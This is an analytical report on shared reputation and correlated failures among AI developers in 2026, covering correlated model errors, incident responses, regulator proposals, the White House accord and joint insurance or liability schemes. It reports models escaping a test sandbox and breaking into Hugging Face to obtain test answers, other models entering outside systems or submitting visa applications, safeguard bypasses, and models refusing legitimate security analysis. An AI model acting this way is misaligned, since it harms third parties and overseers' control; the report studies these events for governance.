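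Anthropic also had an incident, which SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* mentions alongside OpenAI's, so a fall in trust in both companies might reflect each one's own failure. A fall in trust in Google, or in another developer without an incident that summer, would be better evidence of a spillover. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a good baseline for opinion of AI as a whole, because its second round of interviews ended on 19 July, just before the breach became public. Repeating the same questions would show how far opinion had moved, though by then other news would have affected it too.

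### The same wrong answers

People who judge all AI by one model's failure may be partly right, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mainly using data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and one with 349.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. The real models agreed 60 percent of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with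 13 percent for random guesses.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because good exam questions include tempting wrong answers, and human students fall for the same ones. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will also agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Comparing the models with people who got the same questions wrong would show how unusual the models are. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people, though on creative tasks rather than exam questions, and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than the people's did.

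Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a basic design added about 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, the statistical model predicts 60 percent agreement between two models from different companies if both have average accuracy, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation above average. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy raises predicted agreement only from 40 to 45 percent.

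Models probably share errors partly because developers train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Some developers also start from a model that another company has published, or rely on the same suppliers of data and human feedback. Outsiders cannot always see these connections. On the smaller leaderboard, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A customer who bought both as a safeguard could not have known how similar they were.

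### From exam questions to joint failures

The main measure used by Kim and colleagues, agreement on wrong answers, considers only cases in which both models have already failed, so it does not show how often common-mode failures occur. Suppose two models each fail on 5 percent of tasks. Both will fail on one task in 400 if their failures are independent, but on one in 20 if they fail on exactly the same tasks. A hospital that keeps a second company's model as a backup needs to know which rate is closer to the truth.

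Their hiring simulation is closer to a practical test. Each simulated employer used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected model, about 20 percent got none. Competent human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too, because they were unsuited to the job. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected could not count on an independent assessment from the next.

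All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. If more accurate models still tend to make more similar mistakes, newer models' mistakes will be even more alike. But newer models also make fewer mistakes, so joint errors on such questions could still have become rarer. Newer models work as agents that use software and take many steps without supervision, and a multiple-choice test shows little about how those agents fail. It also doesn't test a company's own precautions, such as the barriers that should have kept OpenAI's models inside their test environment.

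Deliberate attacks may be a more serious shared weakness than ordinary errors, which are scattered over time. A method that defeats one model's safeguards sometimes works on other companies' models, and an attacker who finds such a method can use it against several companies on the same day. A developer that learns of the method first can protect its rivals' customers by warning the rivals privately.

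Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, and found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Before Fukushima, nuclear inspectors from other plants similarly shared the assumptions they should have questioned. AI developers that inspect one another's systems would need some tests that do not depend on their own models.

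In the contractor experiment, people generalised less when they learned that systems have little in common. After a disaster, rival developers will be tempted to say that their systems have little in common with the one that failed. A developer could justify this claim if the fault lay in one company's procedures, such as a badly secured test. If the fault came from a method or supplier the companies share, the claim might protect the rivals' sales while leaving their customers exposed to the same failure.

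## What AI developers did after the incidents of 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies were asking for outside control of their industry before the worst accident of 2026 became public. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight. By mid-July the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. OpenAI did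 not disclose the accident until 21 July, so the accident cannot have prompted these proposals.

Fear of the government could have pushed AI developers to regulate themselves. President Trump's administration had taken office intending to leave AI companies alone, but Mythos alarmed its security officials. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes the government's response. In early June, Trump invited developers to let the government test new models for 30 days before release. The same week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the government put export controls on Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff. The controls ended two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help design a common scale for grading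 such weaknesses. Around that time, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released widely on 9 July.

Alarm about one company's product may therefore have delayed a rival's, which would be a mild spillover. But Sol was itself good at hacking, so officials might have delayed it even if Mythos had never existed.

### Three plans for a regulator

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the chief executives' plans, each of which copies an existing body.

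| Proposed by | Existing model | Who would run it | Power over a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency | Could block a model's release from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | A standards body with industry funding and federal oversight | Voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model |
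| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum led by the United States | Certification of countries and companies, with access to models and markets as leverage |

All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before the public could use them, and none wanted American states to write separate rules.

Hassabis's plan is the closest to self-regulation with a regulatory backstop. Its weakness is that it starts with a voluntary period, during which a careless company would lose nothing by staying out. Kahn and Forlini report that reviews would become compulsory only after they had proved reliable, and that Hassabis did not call for mandatory safety protocols. Altman based his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a weak example because, as Meserve pointed out, it could not inspect a plant's safety without an invitation. Altman's version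 would have more force because a country or company without a certificate could lose access to AI models and markets. New York's clearing house disciplined its members similarly, by controlling a service they needed.

Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk publicly welcomed Hassabis's plan, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent." This suggests that these competitors feared one another's accidents more than they hoped to gain from them. But the praise didn't commit them to anything, and a company that was going to face regulation anyway might have preferred the kind he proposed.

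### The breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was a combination of its own models, including Sol and a more capable research prototype.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack and had switched off their usual safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's staff also noticed unusual activity.

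The models were able to run their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company Modal Labs was also a victim. OpenAI shut down the prototype and tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow its research. It also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior.

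### Who got the blame

Some critics blamed OpenAI's management. Jake Williams, a security researcher whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing lab and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. He was predicting that customers would leave and did not report that any had. Later disclosures strengthened the case against OpenAI in particular. Axios found that the company had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, and in September the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier.

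Others blamed the technology. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for several developers, took the breach as evidence that society does not yet know how to build such agents safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, demanded regular independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, rules that would also apply to OpenAI's rivals.

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, was gentler. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and argued that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. He complained that models from several American developers had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because the requests looked like hacking. Its staff used a Chinese model instead.

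Rivals could have responded as Waymo did after the Cruise collision, by publishing evidence that their own systems were safer. Anthropic and Meta lost that option because, in the weeks after the breach, both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

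These disclosures are the clearest sign that one developer's failure changed what its rivals did. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed the similar incidents at other firms. OpenAI's account may have shown its rivals what to look for in their own records. The rivals may also have judged that admitting to incidents would hurt them less while OpenAI was getting most of the attention, or that someone else would expose them if they kept quiet.

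The three companies shared a fault as well as a reputation, because each had tested powerful models in an environment that failed to contain them. The relief valve problem at Three Mile Island was also a shared fault. A customer who became wary of all three developers after August was responding to evidence about each of them.

### The petition

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies,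 according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The petition's text suggests that something other than the breach prompted it, although the breach came first. Its opening, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, expresses concern that companies believe they are close to automating AI research. Anthropic had raised the same concern on 4 June. The organisers may also have begun collecting signatures before 21 July, since a week is a short time to recruit so many people at competing companies.

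The petition's central argument is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is also the argument behind the five-firm table. Comments quoted in The Decoder show that the signers disagreed about a good deal, but they all signed the statement making this argument.

The breach probably did more to change minds inside OpenAI. Altman, who had generally favoured moving fast, described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its training. He later said developers might have to slow down so society could prepare. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident, so this was not a spillover effect.

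### How far the companies check one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to warn one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. This resembles INPO's private network for sharing news of mishaps, but the founders did not give the forum inspectors, grades or penalties like INPO's.

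Competitors have occasionally examined one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results. Anthropic found two OpenAI models more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Tests like these would not have prevented the breach, because it involved an unreleased prototype and the security of OpenAI's internal test environment. To prevent it, a team from another company would have needed access to both.

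Amazon's discovery of the weakness in Fable had bigger consequences because it led to government controls. It shows that one company's engineers can find serious faults in another's model. But a developer might prefer not to let them try, since Anthropic lost the use of its best models for two weeks.

After the breach, the companies first worked together on defending against attacks. In August, OpenAI and more than 130 other companies called for a coordinated response to security threats from AI, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. Companies can cooperate in this way without letting competitors judge their work, as the oil companies did when they shared spill equipment.

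Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that neither OpenAI nor other companies had a formal policy on publicly reporting serious incidents. But in September OpenAI described six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

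GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how little the law required even after the Hugging Face breach. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training and internal use, and giving some legal protection to companies that report early.

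In mid-September OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a new body that would set common safety standards, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which relied on reporting by The Information. Days earlier, Amodei had called for slower development, with stricter tests and audits as models became more capable, and Altman and Musk had supported him. The three companies already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so their interest in another body suggests that they did not think the forum could set those standards. Two weeks later the companies signed an agreement with the president instead.

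### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each developer should establish:

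1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

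The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord has no penalties, and the closest it comes to a threat is a mention in its text that the measures might one day become law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start," while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

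The commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold its board committee's first meeting by the same date. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

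The planned schedule is quick compared with that of Responsible Care, which ran for more than 15 years before outside certification began. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably apply. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also refers to "minimum internal standards," which suggests that each company may write its own. If so, an audit would show whether a company follows its rules but not whether the rules are any good, which was also a weakness of the chemical audits.

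The accord does not define independence either. Desai (2026), in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, points out that a developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls being audited, or set a scope narrow enough to exclude the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and other developers have no right to see the result. None of the four layers gives the companies a role in inspecting one another.

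### A task force and an inquiry

Trump announced the task force on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among its leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A mishap at Anthropic prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By 16 October the task force was telling AI developers in general to report incidents, and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the visa applications were the reason for that instruction, Anthropic's failure led to a new demand on companies that were not involved in it.

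The FTC, which enforces consumer law, could do more than issue warnings. In mid-October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received a 50-page demand covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC told Anthropic's executives to testify. In Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands and that more organisations would hear from the FTC later.

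The FTC inquiry has so far mainly followed the conduct of individual companies, though it could become a punishment for the whole industry. Both companies with confirmed subpoenas had disclosed incidents of their own. A demand to a developer with no known incident would be better evidence that officials were holding the industry jointly responsible. The FTC has not found that anyone broke the law, but an inquiry is expensive in itself. Anthropic has warned investors that this one could force it to change its models.

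Anthropic also told investors it expected to keep receiving disproportionate attention from the government. Amodei is unpopular with Trump's supporters and is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down. If the company is right, it is in a similar position to the responsible firms that activists prefer to target. A company that is singled out has little reason to worry about its rivals' safety. Other developers might also respond by saying less about their own incidents, which is the problem GovAI's proposed legal protection is meant to solve.

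The inquiry may still make the accord partly enforceable. The FTC can act against companies that mislead customers, so a developer that publicly promised an audit and never had one would risk legal action. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the December meeting at which the companies accepted their deadlines.

### Competing explanations

Fear of new laws would explain the accord well. It was signed five weeks before congressional elections, when polls showed widespread worry about AI, and after two of the signatories had reported that their agents had hacked other companies. Trump described the agreement as "a form of protection." OpenAI accepted voluntary audits in the accord, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, charged in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that it had worked to weaken or defeat bills that would make audits compulsory in several states,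 including Massachusetts. A company that wanted audits for their own sake would have had less reason to oppose the bills, unless it objected to their details or to having different rules in each state.

This explanation overlaps with shared reputation, because new law is one of the ways a spillover reaches rivals. The two can be separated by asking what would have prompted the law. In June, officials were reacting to what Mythos could do, not to an accident. By September they were reacting to accidents, but only three of the six signatories had had them. Mascellino does not list Google, Nvidia or xAI among the companies with such incidents, so their signatures are the better evidence that other firms' failures had put pressure on them. That evidence is not strong, because signing was easy, refusing the president in public could have done them serious harm, and Google's Hassabis had proposed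 a more demanding system before the breach.

Security concerns explain the government's role better than the companies'. Officials feared attacks on banks and federal networks, and the accord names hacking and biological and chemical threats. But Anthropic's call in June and the employees' petition were mainly about a different danger, AI that builds better AI.

Sacks has long argued that the large developers want complicated rules to keep out smaller competitors, and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." The chief executives' plans partly support him, because a large company can afford lawyers and certification more easily than a startup can. Willison notes that Anthropic also did not sign an open letter about open-weights models, which anyone can download and many smaller firms depend on. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated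 banning them. The charge fits the petition and the accord less well, because a slowdown at the frontier would hold back the companies that are ahead, and the accord places no duties on anyone who did not sign it.

Many insiders also seem truly frightened. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Such warnings can serve as advertising, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. A resignation is harder to explain as advertising. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the race with OpenAI and said neither company was acting responsibly.

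Sincere worry and fear of law explain most of what the companies did, and both were present before the breach. Shared reputation helps explain August and September, when rivals disclosed similar incidents and companies that had no incidents joined those that did. No executive described the companies as hostages of one another, as INPO's chairman had described nuclear utilities. Nvidia's Jensen Huang came closest at the signing, when he said that safety is how trust is earned.

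### The race went on

Later that summer OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was much better than its predecessors at science, coding and hacking. Meta launched a system for AI agents in September. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented new products designed to let AI act more independently, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

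OpenAI also showed some restraint. It paused parts of its frontier development after the breach, and Altman postponed selling the company's shares to the public until it could be confident in its safety decisions. Unlike signing a petition, these steps cost money. But OpenAI took them after its own accident, and there is little sign that any rival slowed its work in response to that accident.

The companies' warnings may have been sincere even though they kept racing. The five hypothetical firms would also prefer a careful industry, but are careless anyway. The continued race does show that, as of December, fear for their shared reputation had not outweighed the companies' reasons to race. The accord calls for controls on how companies develop models but does not limit how fast they develop them.

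The government's position may have encouraged developers to keep pace with their rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying that China would not pause either. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so halting the whole industry would hurt millions of savers. Like the banks that all lent in New York, a developer has less to fear from taking a risk if it expects the government to tolerate that risk when everyone takes it. The June controls showed that the government was willing to shut off one company's models for two weeks. Shutting off every company's models after a joint failure would do far more damage, and developers have reason to doubt that it would happen.

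## Could AI developers build a body like the nuclear institute?

The accord of September 2026 commits six developers to hire auditors, but it gives them no reason to care about one another's results. Two proposals from late 2025 would give them a financial one. One would make developers insure themselves jointly, and the other would make them pay for one another's disasters. American nuclear operators have been subject to versions of both, so their history is a partial test of the proposals.

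### A shared insurer as inspector

Trout argues that AI developers face a risk like Three Mile Island, a rare and heavily publicised disaster in an industry that much of the public already distrusts. Because developers share a reputation, such a disaster would hurt all of them, and in the worst case society might turn away from AI for a generation. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Electricity demand was also growing more slowly than planners had expected, which contributed to the fall. The Hugging Face breach had no comparable effect on AI, which suggests that only a much worse accident would do the damage Trout describes.

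Free riding would lead developers to take too little care, but Trout thinks this could happen even if all of them were altruists. The reason is the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them determines whether it is taken.

Suppose that releasing a certain model would be a disaster, and that each developer able to build it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 41 percent with five developers and 88 percent with twenty. If a release needed the approval of three developers out of five, the chance would fall below 1 percent. These figures hold only if the developers err independently. If all five trust the same flawed safety test, they will make the same mistake, and a vote will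 not prevent the release.

Trout proposes a law requiring the few developers at the frontier to insure against specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the use of AI to make biological weapons. Each would need about $2 billion or more in cover, and could not get it from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, but he expects them to offer little cover much beyond $500 million. The developers would therefore have good reason to found a mutual insurer. If they failed to agree on one, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

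At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout expects high premiums but thinks the major developers could afford them.

A mutual insurer would have a strong reason to inspect its members. If it had five members and no outside help, a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million. A careless developer could not escape by resigning, because the law would still require it to find insurance. Because members would elect the insurer's board, rivals would also have some say over one another's conduct, which would weaken the unilateralist's curse.

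Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making their customers safer involve mutuals. An investor-owned company, American Nuclear Insurers, covered nuclear operators' liability to the public before 1979. It employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants, but the Three Mile Island accident still happened, and Trout concedes that sceptics have a point there.

He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance and certification for AI agents, though he states that it did not fund the research. A mandate could bring such companies more business, but the mutual he prefers would belong to the developers, not his employer.

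### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI developer causes a disaster and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each was. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Some disasters cause more damage than any single developer could pay for. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate.

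Suppose a disaster costs $100 billion and the developer responsible can pay only $40 billion. Under joint liability, four rivals with risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would split the remaining $60 billion in proportion to their scores, owing $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion. If a thorough inspection would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it would save the rivals an expected $120 million in total. The riskiest rival would save only $48 million of that, so if the inspection cost $60 million, no rival would pay for it alone. Joint liability would give rivals a reason to police one another, but they would still need a body to divide the cost among them.

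Friedman suggests estimating risk from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measure how big a developer is, not how careful it is. A developer could reduce its share by shrinking, but securing its test environments would not reduce it unless inspection results also counted.

Spreading the cost of a disaster could encourage recklessness. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the developer responsible spend all its own money before anyone else pays. He would consider exceptions, because bankruptcy might leave a developer's staff and technology with someone less scrupulous. But a developer that expected an exception would have less reason to fear causing a disaster.

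Nuclear operators have had a similar obligation since Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975. If one operator's accident costs more than its own insurance covers, all the others must contribute, but they owe nothing until that happens. Trout points out that, despite this obligation, they founded a mutual insurer and an effective inspectorate only after Three Mile Island, when they also began to pay premiums in advance. He concludes that joint liability may not be enough by itself.

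The precedent damages Friedman's argument less than it seems to, because only four years passed between the amendment and the accident. The act also capped liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*), so an operator could lose only a limited amount from another's mistake. The same history is a problem for Trout's argument, because the accident and the advance premiums came so close together that nobody can tell whether premiums alone would have produced inspections.

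Both proposals depend on courts holding developers liable. A class action over the Hugging Face breach may be an early test. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a computer-fraud law and reject the defence that its models acted on their own.

### What an insurer can tell about a developer

The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are more doubtful about insurance. In a 2025 paper that Trout discusses, they used the record of cyberattack insurance to argue that insurers would struggle to price an individual AI developer's risk. Premiums would depend on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products, so a careful developer could pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

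Trout replies that insurers can demand particular precautions before they offer cover, as cyber insurers did with stronger login checks, and that even a crude premium would discourage a developer from expanding too fast. He also defends the cyber insurers' record, noting that their claims came to only 32 percent of their premiums in 2017, even though two attacks that year caused about $3 billion in insured losses. This is evidence that the insurers priced their policies profitably, but it does not show that their customers became safer. To do INPO's job, an AI insurer would need staff who could judge a developer's work, and Trout suggests borrowing engineers from the developers.

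A single insurer for the whole industry might also prefer low standards. Trout explains that courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the best practice in its industry, so raising the standard exposes the insurer's weaker customers to more claims. Kierans and colleagues note that courts can require more than common practice. In 1932, for example, a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio, even though tugs commonly had none. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The insurer could then save money only by preventing harm.

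### The accord compared with INPO and Responsible Care

The table shows what developers have agreed to so far, beside the two older programmes.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and staff from other operators | The company itself at first, independent auditors from 2005 | The developer's own team and an outside auditor it hires |
| What they grade | Each plant's performance, from 1 to 5 | Management systems, not results | No grades; the auditor assesses whether controls work |
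| Who sees the results | Every member's chief executive and the insurer | Only a consultant at first; members saw rankings from 2000 | A committee of the developer's own board |
| What a laggard loses | Its peers' respect, cheap insurance and possibly its cover | Membership in principle, though early enforcement was weak | Nothing under the accord itself |
| Public power behind it | A regulator that can close a plant | General safety and environmental law | General consumer law and a White House task force |

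The accord uses auditors, like the later version of Responsible Care, but imposes no consequences, like the early version. A developer's rivals don't see its audit results, so they cannot put pressure on it if it lags behind. The signatories could easily change this by starting each of their regular meetings with every company's audit results, as nuclear executives hear INPO's grades.

Government authority would be harder to add. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board would give the auditors some of the support that INPO gets from the NRC if it could delay a model's release, but not if it could only give advice.

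### Competition and trade secrets

An analogy can be useful even when two technologies differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many used that history as a source of concepts, warnings or bold ideas, none of which requires a close match. Copying an institution is more demanding, because it will work only if AI developers share the conditions that made INPO effective or can find substitutes for them.

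Unlike the nuclear utilities of 1979, AI developers compete for the same customers and fear that any delay will lose them their lead. But New York's banks also competed, and they still let the clearing house examine their books. Friedman adds that many of America's largest law firms jointly own mutual insurers. This is only partly reassuring, because a law firm does not lose its market when a rival finishes its work a few months earlier. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase danger by leading developers to release immature systems sooner. A favourable inspection report could have the same effect. Inspecting every developer on the same schedule would at least stop any of them from gaining time on the others.

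Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to inspection than they first appear. Inspectors would have needed to examine OpenAI's test environment and how the company handled warnings to find the weakness behind the Hugging Face breach, but not how it trains its models. Hatz cites a proposal by Stein and colleagues to have private auditors check governance and security while public bodies run the most sensitive tests on models. Lending engineers between developers for inspections, as nuclear operators do, would be riskier, because an engineer from Google could return from OpenAI with valuable ideas. Permanent inspectors would protect secrets better, though they might lose touch with how the newest systems work.

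### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating their pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged agreement could have harmed paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

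Companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both stricter regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of the industry agreed, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

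A joint inspectorate is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to delay new models. A delay keeps products from customers, a harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, even if it also averts an accident. INPO did not ask utilities to generate less electricity, and their output rose as their plants became more reliable. A body that inspected AI developers' security and circulated reports of mishaps would similarly not need to ask them to hold back products.

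Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) largely agrees, but warns that legal uncertainty is enough to keep developers from cooperating closely. It suggests, among other options, using the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval. Friedman would write an exemption into the law that created joint liability. Lawyers had not settled the matter by November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether coordinating the release of new abilities needed special protection.

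Penalties carry more legal risk than inspections. If the law made insurance compulsory and a mutual refused to cover a startup, the startup's established rivals would have forced it to close. David Sacks's complaint that large developers use safety rules to keep out small ones would then be hard to answer. To prevent this, the law could require the insurer to cover any developer that met published conditions, and let a rejected developer appeal to a public body.

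### Developers outside the club

An industry body of American companies cannot inspect a Chinese developer without its consent or recall a model that people have already downloaded. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model has no direct parallel in nuclear power.

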